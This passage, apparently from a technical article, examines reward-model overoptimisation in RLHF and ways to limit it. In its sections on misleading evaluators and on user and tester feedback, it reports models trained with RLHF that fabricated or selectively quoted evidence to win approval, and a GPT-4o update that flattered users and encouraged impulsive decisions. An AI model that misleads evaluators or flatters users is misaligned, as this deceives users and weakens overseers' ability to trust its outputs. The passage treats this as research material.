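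Voters' choices between two answers were steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. It had dropped by up to 9 points during 2023, but there were few votes then, on a small set of early models. This pattern is consistent with voters rejecting both answers when neither meets some minimum standard, and otherwise picking the better one. If that standard rises, voters reject more pairs, but which answer is better doesn't change.

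The voters themselves seem to have become stricter. Among votes from the same network address, which roughly identifies a person or household, the share of rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also stricter from their first recorded vote.

Harder prompts are the main rival explanation. Adjusting for the prompts' language, length and difficulty lowered the overall trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, but Chen and colleagues could not compare votes on identical prompts because the public log does not contain them. The correction with reference pairs can't distinguish the two explanations either, because it removes any change that affects all models alike, whatever the cause. This makes the correction more useful to a developer, who wants to remove the effects of both possible causes.

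Votes cast in the same week also resembled one another. Allowing for this raised the standard error of the monthly trend from 0.07 to 0.18 points, as if there had been about 15% as many votes. These weekly swings matter much less when comparing two systems that people rated during the same weeks.

If raters' standards rose this fast during an optimisation experiment, and they marked one checkpoint a month as acceptable or unacceptable, approval would drop by about 10 points in six months even if quality stayed the same. On a graph of ratings against training steps, this drop would look just like overoptimisation.

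### Unchanged outputs as a control

Raters' standards can also loosen, which makes a system seem to improve. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written control idea, which was the same both times. Participants did not know that an idea would return.

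Between the rounds, the experimenters fitted an LLM judge to the first round of human ratings and used it for best-of-n selection, choosing six ideas from the same pool of 100 candidates. The average rating of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, but the rating of the unchanged control rose by 0.44. After subtracting each participant's change on the control, the experimenters found a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

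The interval includes a real gain larger than the original 0.29 points, so it is too wide to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the gain from fitting the judge did not last. The control's rise was not statistically significant (interval −0.12 to 1.01). Nearly half of the AI ideas were the same in both rounds, so the selection had little room to raise the average. Without those ideas, the gain was 0.57 points before correction and 0.12 after it, again not significant.

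The design's weakness was that each person had only one control. Individual ratings of the same idea varied so much that the average change in the control had a standard error of 0.28 points. Four controls per person would have halved the standard error if their errors were independent, but the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

The remedy is to rate unchanged outputs alongside new ones. Where possible, a developer should save outputs from every checkpoint and have people rate them all in the same period, in random order, so that any change in standards affects every checkpoint equally. If the rounds must be months apart, each should include a fixed set of old outputs, and the developer can subtract their change in rating from that of the new ones:

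$$(\text{new system} - \text{old system}) - (\text{controls in round 2} - \text{controls in round 1})$$

Saved answers to fixed prompts are a stricter control than an unchanged model, because the prompts users give the model can change from month to month. If the set of saved answers is large, the developer can also avoid showing anyone the same one twice, which matters because familiarity alone might change a rating. Chen and colleagues add that the uncorrected rating is still worth reporting. If users now need more from a system, a corrected rating will not show that they are less satisfied.

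### When labelers and researchers disagree

A control shows whether raters' standards changed, but not whether raters applied the wrong standard throughout. Ziegler and colleagues checked for a wrong standard by having two researchers label 100 of the questions that several labelers had already answered. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

| Who made the two choices | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
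|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(The 46% given earlier for researchers and labelers on the summaries comes from the paper's main text. This breakdown, from its appendix, assigns that figure to pairs of labelers.)

The two columns suggest different problems. If labelers try to apply the researchers' criteria but make random mistakes, they should agree with a careful researcher more often than with one another, as they did on the continuations. On the summaries they agreed more often with one another, which we would expect if they shared a criterion that the researchers did not. This 8-point difference is not conclusive, because the agreement with researchers has an uncertainty of about 5 points.

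A simpler test supports the same reading. The researchers also showed labelers summaries that were just the first three sentences of the text. Labelers preferred these to human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news articles. They also preferred them to the output of the optimised system, which itself mostly copied, so of the options tested, they favoured the one that involved no summarising.

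The labelers were, however, following their instructions, which told them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each system and found that 26 from the optimised system were accurate, compared with only 8 from a system trained on human summaries. The remedy was to instruct and supervise labelers more closely, as the 2020 project did. Collecting more labels would not have helped.

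### Approval and correctness

When answers are either right or wrong, an experimenter can check whether the ones people approve of are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train two models, each with 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

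The story model was trained once with a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena and once with a reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after |
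|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by roughly 24 percentage points for questions about stories, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18. Evaluators reported that the model trained on story questions invented evidence or quoted it selectively. The proxy score and the human ratings both rose, so a developer who compared only those two would not have noticed a problem.

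Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it drastically shortened the stories used in training. In 86% to 88% of cases, by GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was not enough for the model to work out the answer. The reward models received only the question, the possible answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding convincing but could not check it against the story.

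Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and giving both it and the reward model the complete stories. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model scored close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two systems. The original team defended the missing information as typical of real human evaluation.

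The 2024 approval figures still describe what happened to those evaluators, but they are best read as evidence about a scorer that cannot check the facts. With such a scorer, training can improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. The evaluators could not check much either, because they had three minutes and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people some 15 minutes to read.

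### Users and expert testers

Human signals also conflicted in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

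The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had already said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

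OpenAI published no figures on how much users liked the update and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, so its explanation is a judgement. Still, the trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault. It relied partly on the same immediate reactions that training had rewarded, and a larger trial would only have measured those reactions more precisely. The testers gave a few impressions and no statistics, but they judged the model by other standards.

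### When human votes are the target

A developer can also optimise directly for human votes. The proxy score and the human rating are then the same number, so comparing them reveals nothing. The developer needs another gold score, such as correctness, expert review or whether people still find the system useful after a month.

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows how this can go wrong. Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,417 for its Maverick model, enough for second place. The rated model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and it gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. A few days later, the site's operators tested the version that developers could download, and it came 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement and said that it routinely experimented with such variants. The operators replied that Meta should have made it clearer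 that this version was customised for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of its contests and tightened their rules.

Visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers in short, anonymous contests, but their votes were weak evidence about the model that other developers would use.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the site's practices, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release, and that developers could withhold the results of such tests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site. Singh, Nan and colleagues also argue, as Chen and colleagues note, that old contests stop representing current performance as prompts shift and models retire.

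Private testing is again best-of-n selection, applied to whole systems and scored by people. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, luck alone would raise the best rating by about 20 points on average, equivalent to a 53% win rate against an equal opponent. New votes after the release would gradually remove this gain, but not a gain from chatty answers if the new voters also prefer them.

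The operators rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit variants and that a developer who tested fewer than another had not been treated unfairly. They also disputed several of the figures, including one from an experiment in which training on data from the site more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard. They pointed out that an LLM judge decides that benchmark, so the experiment does not show how much the same training would have improved the model's results in human votes.

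## Ways to limit the divergence, and what they cost

To keep the proxy score in line with human ratings, a developer can stop optimising sooner, make the scorer more conservative, or collect new labels as the system changes. These methods address different errors, and all have drawbacks. Researchers have measured the gains from only a few of them, mostly using simulated raters or LLM judges, which may share the scorer's errors.

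### Stopping early

Early stopping ends the optimisation before the scorer's errors outweigh the improvement. It doesn't correct those errors, and the developer gives up any real gains that further optimisation would have brought.

Human ratings of a few checkpoints can show where the ratings peak and optimisation should stop. The proxy score cannot show this because it rises both before and after the peak. In the invented example about answer length, the score kept rising just as fast after the extra words had begun to bore readers. A slowdown in the proxy score doesn't identify the peak either, because gains slow down even with a perfect scorer.

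Suppose a developer saves checkpoints at 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats from the base model, so that $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, is 1, 2, 3 and 4. People compare 800 outputs from each checkpoint with the base model's, and the win rates are 57%, 63%, 61% and 58%. At $d = 0$ the win rate is 50% by definition. The best-fitting curve of the form $50 + ad - bd^2$ has $a = 9.8$ and $b = 2.0$. It peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.2 nats, with a win rate of 62%.

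The position of this peak has a standard error of about 0.18. Missing the peak by twice that amount would lower the win rate by only a quarter of a point, because the curve is so flat there. At *AlpacaFarm*'s price of 30 cents per comparison, the 3,200 ratings would cost $960. A sudden collapse would not fit this smooth curve, so a developer who fears one needs checkpoints closer together. The chosen checkpoint also needs fresh ratings, since the old ones helped to select it, and people should rate all checkpoints in the same period in case their standards change.

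*AlpacaFarm* provides evidence from human ratings for early stopping. Stopping PPO when crowdworkers' ratings peaked would have kept a win-rate gain of about 11 points.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty has much the same effect as early stopping. The penalty is harder to tune, because the developer has to set its strength before training. Trying five strengths takes five runs, while a single run without a penalty yields any number of checkpoints. The penalty also applies to all divergence equally, whatever its effect. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes add divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. PPO also limits how far each update moves the system from a recent version. Gao and colleagues found that this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

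### Several scorers

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues tested three rules. Mean optimisation uses the average score. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance among the $k$ scorers from their average:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(r_i - \bar r\right)^2$$

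In this invented example, three scorers grade three answers, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Odd | 0.5 | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Padded | 1.0 | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

The mean ranks the odd answer above the ordinary one because a single scorer badly overrates it. The other two rules rank the ordinary answer higher. But all three rules rank the padded answer above both, because every scorer overrates it by about the same amount.

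Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. With 12,500 drafts per prompt, combining the models raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model when the labels were clean, and by roughly 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious rules for combining them did not.

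Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably lower the gold score. Preventing overoptimisation with a single scorer took a penalty 20 times as strong. The benefit of the cautious rules added to the gains from larger reward models and more labels.

All these gains are in a simulated rater's scores, and the best-of-n figures compare scores at the largest number of drafts. Where results with a single scorer were already past their peak, a developer could have recovered part of the difference by drawing fewer drafts. The ensemble also takes five times as much compute to train and run, although each member starts from an existing model.

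The title of a paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) states the limit: *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. If each scorer's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces the error variance to 60% of a single scorer's, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. Scorers trained on the same labels from the same pretrained model are likely to share many errors. If the raters favoured confident wording, all five scorers will reward it, and their agreement will make the score look more reliable than it is.

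### Pessimistic scorers

One scorer can also learn to be cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, took a finished reward model and trained it further to minimise

$$\text{(score of best-of-}n\text{ outputs)} - \text{(score of reference outputs)} + \beta \times \text{(loss on the comparisons)}$$

The scores are averages, the reference outputs come from a model trained to imitate human summaries, and $\beta$ here sets the weight of the preference data. The current reward model selects the best-of-n outputs at each step, so training lowers the scores of whatever it would now select, unless the human comparisons support those scores. This can remove overestimates of outputs unlike those the raters saw, but not a bias in the ratings themselves, because the last term, which fits the human comparisons, preserves that bias.

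Xu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. A 32-billion-parameter LLM judge compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the win rate and the KL divergence after PPO.

| Scorer | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9 nats) | 7.2% (193 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (12 nats) | 40.8% (114 nats) |

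With the pessimistic scorer, the system needed no penalty and stayed good at a divergence where an ordinary scorer would probably fail. But its best result beat the ordinary scorer's best by only 0.6 points, a difference that would take tens of thousands of comparisons to establish. A developer who already uses a well-chosen penalty may gain little from switching to the pessimistic scorer.

Best-of-n improved more clearly. With 16 to 128 drafts, the pessimistic scorer reached 37% to 39%, compared with 28% to 34% for the ordinary one. The ordinary scorer's results had not begun to fall at 128 drafts, so preventing a decline does not explain the advantage over this range.

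Xu and colleagues also prove that the method does about as well as best-of-n with any other scorer, provided the comparisons cover the outputs that scorer would select. The proof assumes that some setting of the reward model reproduces human preference exactly, so it does not cover a reward model too simple to represent people's preferences.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, warn about training without new outputs, as in DPO. Most pairs in a preference dataset have a single label, so everyone appears to prefer the chosen output. DPO's loss then keeps shrinking as the implicit score gap between the chosen and rejected outputs grows towards infinity. The loss can shrink even while the probability of the chosen outputs falls close to zero, as long as the probability of the rejected ones falls even further. A stronger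 constraint slows this process but does not change the end result.

One remedy is to train the language model until its implicit score differences match those of a separate reward model, which are finite. A more cautious version maximises the worst-case improvement over a family of reward models that all fit the data reasonably well. The reported results were similar to DPO's when the preference data were unbiased and significantly better when the data were biased.

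### Guarding against regret

Worst-case reasoning can be too cautious. Suppose a scorer gives one answer 3 points and another 2, and the developer allows for errors totalling at most 2 points across the two scores. Ordinary optimisation always chooses the 3-point answer. A standard robust objective maximises the lowest average score that such errors could produce. In this case it chooses each answer half the time, ignoring the scorer's ranking.

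In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead minimise the worst-case regret. Regret is the gap in average score between the chosen system and the best one under the same possible scores. Let $p$ be the probability of the 3-point answer. If the other answer deserved 4 points, the best system would average 4 and the chosen one $3p + 4(1-p)$, a regret of $p$. If the 3-point answer deserved 5, the regret would be $3(1-p)$. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 0.75$. The system still favours the higher-scoring answer but gives the other one a quarter of the time.

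In practice, the method adds a bonus to the scores during training and allows for larger errors as the system moves away from its starting point. Its simulated gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.20 for standard PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each output relative to others for the same prompt. The standard robust objective reached 0.79, lower than PPO and GRPO, which had no protection. These are peak scores, so the comparison assumes ideal early stopping for every method.

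The regret objective spreads the risk over answers with similar scores, but it does not identify which scores are wrong. It will still favour an answer that the scorer overrates by far more than the allowance.

### Fresh labels

New human labels on the current system's outputs can correct errors that the old labels could not reveal. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose the system travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then gains $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \log(d/k))$, and the sum is

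$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the benefit of the extra rounds. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 2$, four rounds add 0.25 × 2 × log 4, or about 0.69. If $\alpha$ is 1, a single round gains 1.65, so four rounds raise the total by about 42%. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.35 but also doubles the number of times the developer must collect labels.

The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It cannot hold for many rounds, because the underlying curve has an infinite slope at zero and so exaggerates the gain from very short steps. Extra rounds leave $\alpha$ unchanged, so they don't reduce the part of the error that Gao and colleagues attribute to noise.

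Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a 7-billion-parameter model as the simulated rater. In each round, the current system answered 1,000 instructions twice and the simulated rater labelled the pairs. They then trained a new scorer and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They compared different ways to use labels from earlier rounds, combine successive scorers and choose each round's starting model.

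Pooling the labels from all rounds worked far better than keeping only the latest ones or sampling a constant total across all rounds. The scorers became more robust over time. For most variants the gains shrank after the third round, and every design still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

The formula predicts a similar slowdown if the total distance is fixed. In the example above, the second round adds 0.35, the third 0.20 and the fourth 0.14. But Wolf and colleagues gave every round the full number of steps, and if each round covers the same distance as the first, the formula predicts equal gains from each. The formula also assumes a constant $\beta$, which conflicts with the growing robustness. Some variants started every round from the original model, so the distances do not accumulate across rounds. The experiment therefore supports repeated labelling more than it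 supports the formula.

With pooling, the fourth scorer learned from four times as many labels as the first, so any improvement could come from having more labels as well as from collecting some of them later. The number of labels matters because in the 2022 experiments, scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A fair test would compare the fourth scorer with one trained on 4,000 labels collected at the start.

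Restarting each round from the original model was the robust choice because it discards bad behaviour learned in earlier rounds, but it also discards useful training and leaves less room for optimisation. Systems that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

Human preferences also give some support for repeated labelling, since labelers in the 2019 Reddit experiment clearly preferred the summaries produced with a retrained scorer. However, training has to wait for people to label new data in every round, and the labelers' shared blind spots affect every new batch.

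### Corrections that need no new labels

Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the same benefit from old labels. When they retrain the reward model, they multiply the loss on each comparison by

$$\frac{\pi(y_w|x)\,\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)\,\pi_0(y_l|x)}$$

so that pairs the current system is likely to produce count for more. With enough labels, this gives the best scorer of its type for the current system's outputs. With a limited number, a few comparisons can receive nearly all the weight, and the result becomes unstable.

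In their language experiments they therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become a million times less likely still keeps about 99% of its weight. They also changed the KL penalty to hold the system close to its version from the previous stage instead of the original model.

That second change accounts for most of the gain. In one set of runs on Reddit summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons with the reference summaries, according to a simulated rater. Moving the reference for the penalty, with the scorer unchanged, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Results for the full method varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so the evidence that the reweighting helps is weak. Weakening the penalty also helped PPO, but less than the full method did. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the labels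 and the verdicts, three stages raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, adapt the reward model as the language model changes. Their reward model receives both the text of an answer and the activations that the language model produced while processing it. After each training step, they update only the part of the reward model that processes these activations and the final layer that produces the score, so the updates add little computing time.

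The updates use new activations, which may help the scorer detect what the system is doing, but no new human labels. For each prompt, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, treats the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains the scorer to widen the gap between them. If the scorer wrongly ranks a padded answer first, the update reinforces that error.

The measured gains are nevertheless substantial. This table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

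| Scorer during reinforcement learning | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% |
| With activations, but never updated | 24.4% |
| With random noise in place of the activations | 25.4% |
| Only the final layer updated, without activations | 31.0% |
| With activations and updates | 34.5% |

The noise result shows that the activations carried useful information. Answers were also about 8% shorter than with the fixed scorer, which is evidence that padding didn't cause the gain. But LLMs judged both these answers and the summaries Huang and colleagues tested, so nobody yet knows how much of the gain people would notice.

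### Judges kept out of training

To check whether any of these methods worked, a developer needs a measure that the optimiser has not already exploited. One option is a held-out judge, an automatic scorer that was not used to train the system, choose its outputs or pick the checkpoint.

In the earlier example with normal noise, half of the winning draft's proxy score of 2.50 was error. Suppose a second, equally noisy judge scores the winning drafts. If its errors are independent of the proxy's, they average zero on these drafts, and it measures the true gain of 1.25. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second judge's scores are too high by 0.6 × 1.25, or 0.75 points, and its measured gain is 2.00. Adding test prompts would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the 0.75-point error.

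A judge of the same kind as the picker misleads when the two share biases. The vision-language judges in Bhatnagar's image study misled in this way even when they came from a different model family than the picker, so a different family is weak evidence of independence. A developer can look for a judge with different training data and methods or, where the task allows, use a program that checks facts or runs code. Length control removes one known bias from a judge, but two judges may share others that nobody has noticed.

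A widening gap between the proxy score and a held-out judge's score is a good reason to stop optimising and collect human ratings. Agreement is less informative, because both may be wrong in the same way. The judge also becomes less independent as a team uses it to make choices. If the team compares 20 checkpoints by the judge's score and releases the highest scorer, that score has become another proxy, and the team needs a different judge for the final score it reports.

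By this standard, some tests of the methods above are stronger than others. Coste and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues each graded their systems with the simulated rater that had supplied the training labels. Xu and colleagues used an LLM judge that had no part in training the scorer, so their test was more independent, although it found only a small advantage over a KL penalty.

### Correcting many automatic verdicts with a few human ones

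Human ratings are the remedy for errors that all automatic judges share, but a small sample gives an imprecise result. Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of automatic verdicts with a small number of human ones. People rate a random sample of the outputs, the judge rates the same sample, and the difference between them corrects the judge's average on the large set:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar J_{\text{large}} + \left(\bar H_{\text{small}} - \bar J_{\text{small}}\right)$$

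Here $\bar J$ is the judge's average verdict and $\bar H$ the human one.

Suppose an automatic judge compares a new system with an old one on 10,000 prompts and picks the new one 58% of the time. Both the judge and people then compare the systems on another 500 prompts, drawn at random from the same source. The judge picks the new system on 300 of them (60%), and people pick it on 260 (52%). The judge's rate is 8 points too high, so the corrected win rate is 58 − 8, or 50%. The uncorrected 58% has a standard error of only half a point, so without the correction the developer would have been confident of an improvement that may not exist.

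The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and people agree on individual pairs. If they agree on 400 of the 500, the corrected figure has a standard error of 2.03 points, compared with 2.23 for the human ratings alone. A refinement gives the judge less influence:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar H_{\text{small}} - w\left(\bar J_{\text{small}} - \bar J_{\text{large}}\right)$$

Setting $w$ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in this example is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 50.8% with a standard error of 1.80 points. This is about as precise as an estimate from 770 human ratings without a judge, but it uses only 500.

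The saving almost disappears when the judge agrees with people less often. If verdicts are evenly split between the systems and the judge agrees with people 65% of the time, as often happens on close pairs, 500 human ratings are worth only about as much as 550 would be without the judge, however many automatic verdicts the developer adds. At 90% agreement, they would be worth close to 1,400.

The sample that humans rate has to come from the systems being compared. A correction measured before optimisation would miss any bias that optimisation has since exploited, so the developer would subtract too little. The developer also needs new human ratings, because the judge may already fit the ones used to train or choose it. The corrected win rate estimates how the same raters would have judged all the outputs, so it won't reflect any invented facts they overlook.
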